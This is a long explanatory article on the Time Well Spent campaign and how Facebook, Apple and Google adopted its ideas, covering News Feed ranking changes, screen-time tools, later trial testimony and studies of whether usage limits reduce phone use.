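# How Facebook, Apple and Google took up the ideas of Time Well Spent

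## What was Time Well Spent, and why did the companies respond in 2018?

Time Well Spent was a campaign, and for a time a nonprofit organisation, that argued people should judge technology by whether it serves their intentions, not by how long they spend using it. Tristan Harris, then a designer at Google, started it in 2013 with a slide presentation to his colleagues. In 2018 several of the companies he had criticised took up the campaign's language. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made "time well spent" a goal for the year, and Google, Apple, Facebook and Instagram (which Facebook owns) announced tools for tracking and limiting use.

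The campaign opposed judging apps by time spent, the minutes people use them. Companies that made their money from advertising had long treated this as a main measure of success. Harris wanted a different measure, but he doubted that companies would adopt one while advertisers funded them.

### The argument about attention

A subscription brings in the same money however long the customer stays, but advertising brings in more when people stay longer, as Harris told PBS NewsHour in January 2017. Designers therefore look for ways to keep people in the product and bring them back the next day. In *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, a talk at Stanford University, Harris (2017) gave the example of his own start-up, Apture, whose software helped readers of a web page look into whatever caught their interest. He recruited a dozen people by promising to help the world learn. But he sold the software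 to publishers such as The Economist by telling them that readers would spend more time on their sites, and the company had to deliver that. He thought Zuckerberg faced the same dilemma with far more money at stake. Facebook could depend on capturing users' attention even if nobody there wished them harm.

Competition makes it hard for a company to limit how much of people's time it seeks. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), the transcript of a session with British MPs, Harris asked them to imagine a Facebook that was content with thirty minutes of each user's day. New rivals keep competing for the same limited hours, so Facebook would have to become more persuasive just to keep its thirty minutes.

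Harris argued that checking notifications works like playing a slot machine. The machine pays out unpredictably, and people keep pulling the lever because the next pull might bring something. Infinite scroll, a feed that never ends, removes what he called a stopping cue, such as the bottom of a glass, which prompts a drinker to ask whether to have more. He also described Snapchat's streaks, which count the consecutive days on which two friends have messaged each other. Teenagers keep sending messages so as not to lose the count.

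In Harris's view, software that picks content for each user made all this more powerful. It chooses from millions of items the one most likely to keep that person looking at the screen, and it improves with every click. He compared it to the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment from AI safety in which a machine wrecks the world in pursuit of a trivial goal. He concluded that somebody had to change the software's goal, because telling people to manage their phones better was like telling someone to manage their relationship with a chess program that keeps beating them.

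Harris answered the objection that people choose to click by arguing that a click is poor evidence of what they want. In *How better tech could protect us from distraction*, a talk from December 2014, he described getting an email saying that someone had tagged him in a photo. He knew that opening it would take him twenty minutes, but knowing this did not stop him the next time. Griffith (2016), in *Why Does the Consumer Internet Prey on Our Time?*, granted that heavy use must mean the services do something right, but she added that giving up email, or a messaging service that all one's friends use, is impractical. Much of Harris's case rested on an insider's stories, analogies and knowledge of design, with little measurement of how much of their use people regret. In one of his most striking examples for the MPs, Facebook prompted a user to tag a friend who had stopped using the site so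 that the friend would come back, though he then told them he was not accusing Facebook of doing exactly that.

### From a slide deck to a nonprofit

Harris had studied at Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab, where the psychologist B.J. Fogg taught students how technology can change behaviour. He joined the Gmail team after Google acquired Apture. He recalled that his colleagues discussed how to make email engaging but never quite got to asking when it improves anyone's life. He decided to leave, but first set out his concerns in a presentation called "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention".

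Marsden published the transcript in *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing*. Harris listed five human weaknesses that products can exploit. People underestimate how much time a click will take, chase unpredictable rewards, fear missing something important, act on impulse when nothing slows them down, and decide badly under stress. He wrote that successful products compete by exploiting these weaknesses, so a company that stops sacrifices growth. He thought only a very large institution could change this, and he estimated that Google influenced more than 11 billion interruptions a day. He also thought Google had the right incentives, since its main business was to answer a search and let people get on with their lives. But by 2017 he counted Google, because of YouTube, among the companies whose share price depends on holding attention.

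Harris sent the deck to about ten people. The next morning 150 colleagues had it open at the same time, and later that day 450 did. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, heard about it in three meetings. An executive then let Harris study ethical design, and Harris chose the title design ethicist. Some colleagues were receptive, but Bianca Bosker, who profiled him for The Atlantic, said in KCRW's *Gadget addiction prompts calls for a "slow tech" movement* that he met "inertia internally" because fixing products took priority over rethinking them.

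Harris left Google in 2016 to work on Time Well Spent, according to a biography from Deutsche Telekom. RadicalxChange's page on Joe Edelman says that Edelman coined the phrase for a family of metrics like those he had developed at the hospitality site Couchsurfing. In 2018 Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando founded a successor organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, whose *About Us* page traces its origins to the Google presentation. It opened on 4 February, according to Quartz, a few weeks after Zuckerberg had adopted the phrase "time well spent".

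### What the campaign asked companies to change

Harris made his fullest early statement of demands in the 2014 talk. He asked company leaders to adopt a new metric, their product's net positive contribution to human life, and gave the example of Couchsurfing, which matches travellers with strangers who offer a free couch. From 2007 the company estimated how many hours a guest and a host had spent together, asked both how good the experience had been, and subtracted the time they had spent on the website, although other companies counted that time as success. Harris suggested that a professional network could similarly count the job offers that people were excited to get, and a dating service could count fulfilling relationships instead of swipes. Measures like these depend on asking people what they valued, and Harris largely did not address the risk that a company evaluating itself could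 choose flattering questions.

His second demand concerned design, especially defaults. In the 2013 deck he proposed that Google group notifications into digests by default, delay unimportant ones, and put temptations further away while people are trying to finish something. In his 2014 talk he added a chat program that lets a user mark herself as busy for 30 minutes. It holds her messages until she is free, but a sender can still interrupt with something important. Fortune (2018) reported that in March 2018 he was still asking how to make default settings "work for everybody" and how to persuade Apple to build a phone that interrupts people less. The emphasis on defaults follows from his argument that products wear down self-control. If they do, the people who find a setting and switch it on will mostly be those who need it least.

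The third demand was to change how technology companies make money. "We need to change the incentive," Harris told PBS NewsHour, and he said there would be a problem as long as the companies depended on advertising. At Stanford he raised the possibility of people paying for Facebook. He also wanted better products to earn outside recognition, similar to organic food labels and green building certificates, and premium space in app stores. In Futurism's *Our Smartphones Should be Enhancing Our Lives, Not Taking Them Over*, Max Stossel, a colleague at Time Well Spent, similarly called for new business models, metrics and design systems.

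Harris did not expect companies that sell attention to change voluntarily. When a student at Stanford asked how to get Snapchat to drop its streaks, he said it couldn't be done. He looked instead to device makers such as Apple and Samsung, because their home screens and notification systems stand between people and the products competing for their attention. He also looked to governments.

### Criticism from former Facebook executives

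By the end of 2017, people who had built Facebook were making the same argument as the campaign. Sean Parker, the company's founding president, said in November that the thinking behind such applications had been "How do we consume as much of your time and conscious attention as possible?" In Axios' *Sean Parker unloads on Facebook*, he called likes and comments a feedback loop that exploits a weakness in human psychology, and said the founders had understood this and done it anyway.

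Chamath Palihapitiya, who worked at Facebook from 2007 to 2011 and ran user growth, told a Stanford audience that same month that he felt "tremendous guilt". The press picked up his remarks in December, when SiliconANGLE's *Social media is ripping apart society, says former Facebook executive* (2017) quoted him on the "dopamine-driven feedback loops" he had helped create. Facebook replied, in a statement that Gizmodo covered, that it had been a very different company when he worked there. The reply was partly fair, since Palihapitiya had been gone for six years. Neither man offered evidence of harm to users, but both gave first-hand accounts of intent, which an outside critic could only infer.

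### Facebook's post on passive use

In the same month, Facebook published its own reading of the science in *Hard Questions*, by Ginsberg, its director of research, and Burke, one of its research scientists. *Hard Questions* accepts that time on social media can leave people feeling worse, but argues that the effect depends on how they use it. Well-being tends to be lower with passive use, which means reading or watching without interacting with anyone, and higher with active use, such as messages and comments between friends.

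Their best evidence against passive use came from an experiment at the University of Michigan. Researchers randomly assigned students either to read Facebook for 10 minutes or to post and talk to friends on it, and the readers were in a worse mood at the end of the day. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a survey, but the experiment compared two ways of using Facebook, so it does not show whether the readers would have felt better without it. *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance* (2022) also questions whether a 10-minute treatment reveals anything about long-term effects.

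The other studies fit the distinction less well than the post implied:

- A survey analysed by researchers at UC San Diego and Yale tied heavy clicking to worse mental health. People who opened roughly four times the average number of links, or gave twice the average number of likes, rated their own mental health below the average. Ginsberg and Burke admitted that the causes were unclear. Liking a post is also a mild form of interaction, so this is awkward evidence against passive use.
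- Facebook ran its own study with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University. Users who had more direct exchanges with others, through messages, comments and posts on each other's pages, said that they felt better supported, less depressed and less lonely. The link was stronger with close friends, and merely broadcasting status updates did not help.
- At Cornell, stressed students who scrolled through their own profiles for five minutes felt more self-affirmation than students who looked at a stranger's. Scrolling through one's own profile is passive by the post's definition, and here it helped.
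- In a Cornell follow-up, students under stress were twice as likely as others to choose Facebook from a set of websites. That shows what they reached for. Whether it made them feel better is another question.

Later research made the evidence even less clear. *Taking a break* (2019) analysed data on 78 people and found no significant correlation between time on social networks and well-being, but passive use was associated with slightly higher life satisfaction. *Don't put all social network sites in one basket* (2021) analysed survey data, covering 703 people for Facebook, and linked passive use to lower well-being only indirectly, through comparison with people who seem better off. It also linked active use to more negative feeling.

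Facebook's test also differed from Harris's, because he asked whether people got what they wanted from their time, while Ginsberg and Burke asked whether people interacted. Someone may enjoy half an hour of quiet reading but regret joining an argument in the comments. Ginsberg and Burke did write that Facebook wanted to be "less about spending time" and had accepted short-term losses in some engagement figures to improve the News Feed. The new measures were modest. Facebook launched Snooze, which hides a person, page or group for 30 days, and pledged $1 million for research on young people and technology.

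### The investors' letter to Apple

Apple came under pressure from its shareholders. On 6 January 2018 the activist investment firm Jana Partners and CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, which together owned about $2 billion of Apple's shares, wrote to its board. Sheehan (2018) reproduced the text in *Letter from JANA Partners & CalSTRS to Apple, Inc*. The investors cited work by the psychologist Jean Twenge, who had found that American teenagers who spent three or more hours a day on electronic devices were 35% more likely to have a risk factor for suicide than those who spent under an hour, and that those who spent five or more were 71% more likely. These are correlations, which could arise because unhappy teenagers turn to their phones more. The investors conceded that the research was not definitive, but thought it would "defy common sense" to suppose that more than four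 and a half hours of use a day had no effect on a developing brain.

The investors asked Apple to convene a committee of experts, share information with researchers, give parents more tools, explain those tools to parents, and put a senior executive in charge of annual progress reports. They suggested that parents could enter a child's age when setting up a phone and get suitable options, including limits on screen time and hours of use. They complained that Apple's existing controls mostly let parents allow a function or shut it off. They also argued that the changes posed no threat to Apple, because its business does not depend on excessive use. Harris had made much the same point about device makers two months earlier. But the investors asked for far less than he did. They wanted optional controls for parents and did not ask for calmer defaults for adults.

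Apple replied within two days that it had offered parental controls since 2008 and was working on new features, according to Fortune's *Apple Says It Looks Out for Kids* (2018), a Reuters report. Business Insider's *Apple didn't know that activist investors wanted it it take on child* reports that the company had received only a "courtesy call" shortly before the letter came out. The investors may therefore have hurried or enlarged a project that Apple had already begun, but the public record does not show which.

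The Center for Humane Technology credits Time Well Spent with having "sparked product changes at Facebook, Apple, and Google". The case is clearest for Facebook, whose chief executive used the campaign's own phrase. Google had Harris's deck in its files for five years before it acted, and Marsden allowed that a sceptic might see its programme as pre-emptive public relations. The announcements of 2018 came in this order:

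- January: Zuckerberg pledged to make time on Facebook "time well spent", and Facebook announced a change to its News Feed.
- May: Google announced Digital Wellbeing, its programme of tools for reporting and limiting phone use.
- June: Apple announced Screen Time, with usage reports, app limits and parental controls.
- 1 August: Facebook and Instagram announced tools to monitor time in their apps, a launch covered in Quartz's *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning*.

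## What did Facebook change after Zuckerberg's pledge?

In 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in the News Feed, the personalised stream of posts that users scroll through, and gave people tools to track their own use. The ranking change mattered far more than the tools. Facebook announced that people were spending 50 million fewer hours a day on the site, but that drop came from changes it had made in 2017, before the pledge.

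### The pledge and the News Feed announcement

On 4 January 2018 Zuckerberg published a personal challenge for the year. He promised to protect users from abuse, to defend against interference by foreign states, and to make sure that "time spent on Facebook is time well spent". DW's *Zuckerberg makes 'fixing' Facebook a personal goal* (2018) noted that he did not explain how he would do this.

To carry out his pledge, Zuckerberg announced a new goal for Facebook's product teams a week later, on 11 January. The goal changed from "helping you find relevant content" to helping people have "more meaningful social interactions", according to *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018), a Reuters report published by Fortune. He expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall in the short term. NBC News' *Facebook says big changes are coming to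 your news feed* reports that he again used the campaign's phrase, "time well spent", in the post.

Zuckerberg gave the teams a narrower goal than "time well spent". It concerned only interaction, in line with the theory of active and passive use that Facebook's researchers had published in December 2017.

### Ranking by meaningful social interactions

Facebook explained its ranking to publishers in a webinar in February 2018. *Facebook webinar re*, Berke's (2018) notes on the session, lists four steps. The software collects the posts available from a user's friends and from publishers, looks at signals about each post, predicts how that user will respond, and combines the results into a score. Posts with the highest scores go to the top.

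Adam Mosseri, who then ran News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would now also predict which posts a user would want to discuss with friends. It already ranked posts by signals such as how many people reacted to them, commented on them or shared them. His examples of posts that prompt discussion were a friend seeking advice, a friend asking for travel tips, and a news article or video that sets off a long discussion. Posts from friends and family would rank above public content.

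Mosseri warned businesses and publishers that their Pages might reach fewer people because space in the feed is limited. He said that Pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments would lose the most reach, while public posts that started conversations would do better. He pointed out that live videos got six times as many interactions as ordinary ones. Facebook would continue to demote "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting, and users could still put chosen Pages at the top of their feeds.

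Facebook did not publish the weights behind all this. They came out in September 2021, when Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported on internal documents for the Wall Street Journal. Facebook had a formula for how much meaningful interaction a post produced:

- A like earned one point.
- An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five.
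- A significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP earned 30.

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before any multiplier, one significant comment earned as many points as 30 likes. A BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If only a tenth of those comments counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 48,000 likes before any multiplier.

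Zuckerberg had described a better measure to investors in January 2018. According to the transcript *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, he said the company would count the interactions, on Facebook or elsewhere, that people reported as meaningful. He added that Facebook had surveyed thousands of users for years about what they valued. Counting the interactions people found meaningful resembles the Couchsurfing metric that Harris admired. But the point system counted actions, so an angry comment could score as well as a kind one.

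### The 50 million hours

On 31 January 2018 Facebook (2018) reported its results for the last quarter of 2017 and announced that it had cut time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. Zuckerberg put this at about 5% of all use, which implies a total of about a billion hours a day. Facebook had 1.4 billion daily users, so the total works out to about 43 minutes a day per user, and the cut to just over two minutes.

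The quarter in which the drop occurred ended four days before Zuckerberg's pledge and eleven days before Facebook announced the News Feed overhaul. Zuckerberg attributed the drop to changes in video recommendations and other adjustments for quality that Facebook had made during the quarter, and the press release mentioned showing fewer viral videos. *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) credited the drop to the overhaul, but an NPR report on the site of WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, stated that the figure did not reflect it.

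The timing counts in Facebook's favour in one respect, because the company had already accepted some loss of viewing before it adopted the slogan. David Wehner, the chief financial officer, told investors that changes made to improve quality had contributed to a quarterly fall of 700,000 daily users in the United States and Canada. Worldwide, daily users were still up 14% from a year earlier.

### Zuckerberg's case to investors

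Facebook's shares fell 4% on the news of the lost hours. Zuckerberg answered on the earnings call that those hours had been worth little. He argued that people will put up with an advertisement to see something they care about, but are more likely to skip a viral video they have just come across if it comes with one. By his argument, an hour of interacting with friends earns Facebook more than an hour of watching videos.

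Wehner explained that Facebook made less money per minute from passive video, and that the number of advertisements it could show in the News Feed depended more on how many posts people viewed. Someone who spends five minutes scrolling through friends' posts passes more places for an advertisement than someone who spends five minutes watching one video. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, said Facebook was not making the change for the sake of revenue, but that the effect on revenue was "certainly not clearly negative".

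Facebook's revenue in the quarter was 47% higher than a year earlier, according to its accounts, although people had spent less time on the site than they otherwise would have. The number of advertisements shown rose by only 4%, while the average price rose by 43%. Harris had argued that a company paid by advertisers could not afford to stop maximising the time people spent on its site, but Facebook showed that it could afford to lose some of that time, at least when it chose the least profitable minutes.

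### What the internal documents revealed

Facebook had another motive that it did not mention to investors. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, Hagey and Horwitz reported, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually stop coming. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then gave a business reason as well, saying that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

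By these standards the change worked. Facebook's tests in August 2018 found that people spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of people who used Facebook each day had mostly improved. The company gave up some of the time people spent on the site in return for more frequent use. Wanting more loyal users does not rule out wanting healthier ones, but it makes the change look less like the sacrifice that Zuckerberg had described.

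The effect on what people read was worse. In the summer of 2018 many users told Facebook's data scientists in repeated surveys that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He had an interest, since BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, but Facebook's own researchers heard much the same from political parties. In April 2019 two of them reported that one Polish party's social media team blamed the algorithm for its shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Parties in Spain had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement.

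These are people's accounts of their own behaviour, and politics in both countries was turning nastier for other reasons. Facebook's experiments are better evidence. One part of the formula raised a post's rank if the software predicted that people would keep commenting on it and resharing it in a long chain. In early tests, weakening this part for posts about health and civic matters reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. She told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI stood for meaningful social interactions, a measure that Facebook had introduced for the sake of users' well-being.

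Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but the researchers had complained that the ranking made things worse, not that it had started them. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, answered more directly, saying that people will exploit any system that optimises for something and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. By August 2021 the company was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content.

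*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation, found that Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017. The pledge therefore did not cause this change, although the 2018 formula kept the weight. Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of the investigation.

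The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the "love" emoji carried the same weight as "angry" and that people used it some 25 to 30 times as often, so the formula promoted far more posts that drew "love" than posts that drew "angry". Facebook had not singled out anger for extra weight, though a rarely used emoji can still promote the worst posts. Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero. Its data scientists found that users then got less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before.

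### The August 2018 tools

The tools that Facebook and Instagram announced on 1 August 2018 left the feed alone and gave users information about themselves. Ranadive and Ginsberg, in *New Tools to Manage Your Time on Facebook and Instagram*, described three features, which users could find on each app's settings page:

- A dashboard showed the average time a person spent in the app, with a bar for each day.
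- A daily reminder alerted users when they reached a number of minutes that they had chosen.
- A mute setting limited the app's push notifications for a while.

The reminder was opt-in, and users could dismiss the alert and keep using the app. They could also change or cancel the reminder at any time. The dashboard covered only one app on one device, so someone who used Instagram on a phone and a tablet had to add up two totals.

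Instagram later made the reminder less flexible. At first users could set a limit as low as ten or even five minutes a day, according to MacRumors' *Instagram Limits Users' Ability to Limit How Much Time They Spend* (2022). In February 2022 Instagram raised the lowest option to 30 minutes. A spokesperson told Vanian (2022), in *Instagram just made it harder to limit your time on the app*, that Instagram had recently introduced Take a Break, a full-screen reminder with ten-minute intervals, and did not want to send people several notifications at once.

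The explanation is weak, because the two features measure different things. Take a Break counts continuous use, while the daily limit counts total use over the day. A person who opens Instagram ten times a day for two minutes each time would have set off a 15-minute daily limit, but will never see a ten-minute break reminder or reach the new 30-minute minimum. Vanian suspected a commercial motive, since the company had just reported Facebook's first ever fall in users, but he had no direct evidence.

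The dashboard people used to set their limits may also have been inaccurate. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Civil Enforcement Complaint* against Meta, Facebook's parent company, alleges that Meta learned its "Time Spent" tools were giving people inaccurate data but kept them because withdrawing a wellness feature would look bad. Vermont Attorney General (2023) similarly accuses Meta of deceiving consumers by promoting the tool. These are claims by Meta's opponents in litigation, and Meta has contested Tennessee's case at trial.

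### Did time spent cease to be a goal?

Facebook had made time spent a goal before 2018. In a 2015 email, Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing it by 12% in 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). Jurors saw the email in February 2026 at a trial in Los Angeles, where Mark Lanier represented a young woman who accused Meta and YouTube of addicting her as a child. AAP, the Australian news agency, reported that emails from 2014 and 2015 contained similar aims. Tennessee's lawyers also quote a company document from November 2016 that gives the overall goal as "total teen time spent".

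In a deposition played at a separate trial in New Mexico, Zuckerberg testified that time spent had been a major goal until "sometime during 2017" (Lee, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*, 2026). That would put the decision to drop it before the pledge, and it fits with the cuts to viral video late that year. In Los Angeles, Lanier confronted him with his earlier assurance to Congress that he did not give the Instagram team goals for increasing time spent. He replied that the company had once had such goals, but that he had decided to focus on "utility and value instead" (Daily Journal, *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*, 2026). He still regarded time spent as a proxy for value, because people use a valuable thing more. Lanier asked whether people also use an addictive thing more. Zuckerberg agreed that this could be true, but did not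 think it applied.

Lanier then produced a document from 2022 whose "milestones" for Instagram projected that the average user's time would rise from 40 minutes a day in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle report in *Takeaways*, for CNN, that Zuckerberg denied these were goals and called them what the company expected to see "if we do good work". His denial has some support, because the projected rise of 15% over three years, or less than 5% a year, is modest compared with the 12% he had wanted in 2016 alone. But staff who read that good work would produce 46 minutes could easily conclude that 46 minutes was the goal.

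Another document is harder to reconcile with his account. According to Duffy and colleagues, Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, said in it that Reels, the app's short videos, had raised time in the app to a record. His personal "stretch goal" was to put Instagram on course to overtake TikTok in time spent. Zuckerberg answered that the company was measuring its progress against competitors. Harris had described this competition for users' time to British MPs. Watching short videos is also largely passive, and Facebook had cut back on viral video in 2017 because it thought passive watching did people little good.

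Testimony about particular decisions supports the same conclusion. In an Associated Press report published by Fortune (2026), a former employee said that Meta had refused to turn on a break reminder by default because of "core metrics" for how long and how often people used its apps. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, rejected Zuckerberg's testimony altogether. He told the Associated Press, in Education Week's *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026), that executives had protected inherently addictive features, such as visible like counts.

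Meta maintained its denial in August 2026, when Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice president of product, told a jury in Tennessee that "our algorithm is not tuned to maximize time spent". She also disputed that the company has a reason to do so. She testified that Instagram has fresh advertisements for someone who visits for a few minutes, but shows fewer and staler ones to someone who stays for half an hour (MLex, 2026). This gives good reason to doubt the state's claim, in its complaint, that a user who goes from one hour a day to five sees roughly five times as many advertisements. But even if Meta earns less from later minutes than from earlier ones, it still earns something, and several short visits a day would suit the business very well. Lyons's denial was also about how the algorithm ranks posts, while Mosseri's stretch goal was about what he wanted from the product as head of Instagram.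 Both can be true, and together they suggest that Meta dropped time spent as a formal target for its teams but continued to judge its success by it.

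## What did Apple and Google build, and do the tools reduce phone use?

In 2018 Apple and Google added tools to their phones that show people how much they use the phone, let them set a daily limit on an app, and hold back notifications. In two randomised trials of other developers' software, people who could set limits or get repeated reminders spent 20 to 30 minutes less a day on the apps concerned. There is little good evidence about Apple's and Google's tools, and an adult can override the limits immediately.

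### What the 2018 tools do

Apple's and Google's tools both track how much people use their phones. Apple's *iOS 12 introduces new features to reduce interruptions and manage Screen Time* (2018) describes daily and weekly reports of the minutes a person spends in each app, the notifications each app sends, and how often the person picks up the device. Ellis's *Try out Digital Wellbeing to find your own balance with Pixel* (2018) introduced Google's dashboard, which is similar but counts unlocks instead of pickups. Both tools cover every app on the phone, whereas the dashboard in Facebook and Instagram covered only the app in which it appeared. Screen Time can also add up a person's use of several Apple devices.

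The second group of tools limits use. Apple's App Limits feature sets a daily time limit for an app, a website or a whole category, such as games. During hours the user chooses, Downtime blocks everything except phone calls and apps the user has exempted. Google's app timers set a time limit for a single app, and in 2019 Google announced that they would also cover individual websites in its Chrome browser.

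The third group of tools reduces interruptions. Apple began grouping notifications and let users send an app's notifications straight to a list without an alert. Its bedtime mode dims the screen and hides notifications until morning. Google's Do Not Disturb can hide notifications as well as silence them. Google's Wind Down turns on Do Not Disturb near bedtime and fades the screen to grey, to help people put the phone down.

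Harris had asked Google in 2013 to deliver notifications in digests by default. Apple's tools group notifications on the lock screen, but each one still arrives when an app sends it. Google came closer with YouTube, which let users receive its notifications in one daily digest at an hour they chose, though the digest was off by default. Google's *Technology for today's world* also describes a YouTube page that shows how long a person has watched and a reminder to take a break after a time the user sets. YouTube's tools are a harder test of Google's intentions than Android's, because YouTube earns advertising money while people watch.

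Google released its phone tool more gradually than Apple. Apple released Screen Time in the autumn of 2018 in a free update for iPhones as old as the 5s. Google started that August with a trial version for owners of its own Pixel phones.

### How a 30-minute limit works

Suppose someone with an iPhone wants to limit Instagram to 30 minutes a day. She opens Screen Time in the settings, picks Instagram from the list of her most used apps, taps "Add Limit" and chooses 30 minutes. The phone warns her when the time is nearly up and covers the screen when it runs out. According to MacRumors' *Use App Limits and Downtime in iOS 12*, she can then tap "Ignore Limit" and choose either another reminder in 15 minutes or no limit for the rest of the day. The limit resets at midnight.

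An Android user can set a timer for an app, such as 30 minutes, from the Digital Wellbeing dashboard. The phone reminds her as the limit approaches, and after that she can't use the app "unless you cheat!", as Google put it. She can easily get around the limit by changing the timer.

An iPhone user can put a passcode on the Screen Time settings, but an adult who chose the code also knows it. In *Android's Pause Point cured my doomscrolling*, the technology journalist Jason Cipriani (2026) recounts setting a two-hour daily limit for social media on both iPhone and Android. He soon got into the habit of tapping the bypass button, entering the passcode and scrolling on, and he eventually turned the limits off.

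The same limit is much stricter when a parent sets it. A child whose time has run out can take one more minute and then has to send a request for more to the parent's device, according to Apple's *Use Screen Time on your iPhone or iPad*. Parents can also read the child's activity report on their own phone and schedule hours when the child's device is off limits. These controls gave the investors who wrote to Apple in January 2018 much of what they wanted for parents.

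Google already had such controls in its Family Link app, which let parents limit screen time, block apps, lock a device remotely and see reports of what their children used. Consumer Reports' *Apple Unveils New Screen Time Controls With iOS 12* pointed out that Android users had been able to monitor a child's activity from their own phones for nearly a year. In 2018 Google extended Family Link to teenagers' existing accounts, and in 2019 it announced limits for individual apps and a way to award bonus time. Both systems therefore let adults dismiss the limits they set for themselves but kept children from simply dismissing the limits their parents set.

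### Google's figures from 2019

A year after announcing Digital Wellbeing, Google reported in *Find your balance with new Digital Wellbeing tools* that app timers had helped people stick to their goals more than 90% of the time, and that people who used Wind Down had cut their nightly use by 27% on average.

Neither figure shows that the tools caused a change. Someone who spends 40 minutes a day on Instagram and sets a timer for an hour will meet the goal nearly every day without doing anything differently, and Google did not report how people's timers compared with their usual use. People tend to turn on a bedtime tool like Wind Down when they have already decided to go to sleep earlier, and some of them would have managed without it. Others turn it on after a run of unusually late nights, when their phone use was likely to fall back to normal. Google could have measured Wind Down's own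 effect by offering it to a random half of a group of willing users and comparing the two halves, but it published no such comparison.

### The largest experiment on limits

The best evidence on time limits comes from an experiment of this kind. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram ads. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an app built for the study to record their use. The economists studied six things that people find tempting to use: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these.

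A random 60% of participants could set daily limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so nobody could raise one on impulse. Over 12 weeks, this group used the six apps 22 minutes (16%) less per day than the group without limits. Limits were optional, but 78% set one tight enough to restrict them and kept using limits into the final weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

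The economists also tested whether a temporary cut in use would last. They paid a separate random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less during that time. They used them 19 minutes a day less than others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues took this as evidence that use is partly habit. They combined both results in an economic model and estimated that people would use the apps 31% less if they had no trouble controlling themselves.

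People who could set limits reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep because of their phones. Their overall well-being improved only slightly, and that improvement could have been due to chance.

Screen Time or an Android timer would probably reduce phone use less than the limits in the experiment did. The surveys asked participants how much they would ideally use each app and then encouraged them to set limits to match, and Allcott and colleagues expected that the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) add that people rarely use the limits built into phones and apps, partly because companies hide them in settings menus. The participants were also volunteers, and the study took place in the first months of the pandemic, although the effect of the limits stayed fairly stable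 as the pandemic developed.

The biggest difference is how easily people can override a limit. When a Phone Dashboard limit ran out, some participants could extend it immediately, as on an iPhone. Others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes first, and some could not extend it at all. The economists assigned these versions at random, so they can measure how much a limit reduces phone use when people can extend it immediately. But the 2021 paper reported only the average effect across all versions, and in June 2026 Allcott and colleagues still described the comparison as work in progress.

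### Reports and reminders

The experiment also provides weak evidence about usage reports. Everyone had Phone Dashboard, including the people without limits, so everyone could look up their own screen time, and the surveys reminded them of it. Allcott and colleagues found that use stayed fairly steady in the group with neither limits nor payments. The evidence is weak because there was no group without reports to compare them with, but it gives little reason to think that seeing their screen time is enough to change how much people use their phones.

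*Active nudging towards digital well-being* (2025), a rare test of the iPhone's own features, compared tracking screen time alone with using the phone's tools more actively. It followed 17 people for seven days and found no significant difference in time spent on their phones. A study this small could detect only a large effect, so it can't settle whether Apple's tools work.

Reminders that people can dismiss did better in a trial of Wellspent, an iPhone app. Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues randomly assigned 70 iPhone users, average age 26, to use the app or carry on as usual (*Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, 2026). Those assigned to Wellspent chose the apps they found problematic and how long they could scroll before a reminder filled the screen. They could close the reminder and continue, but it came back every few minutes.

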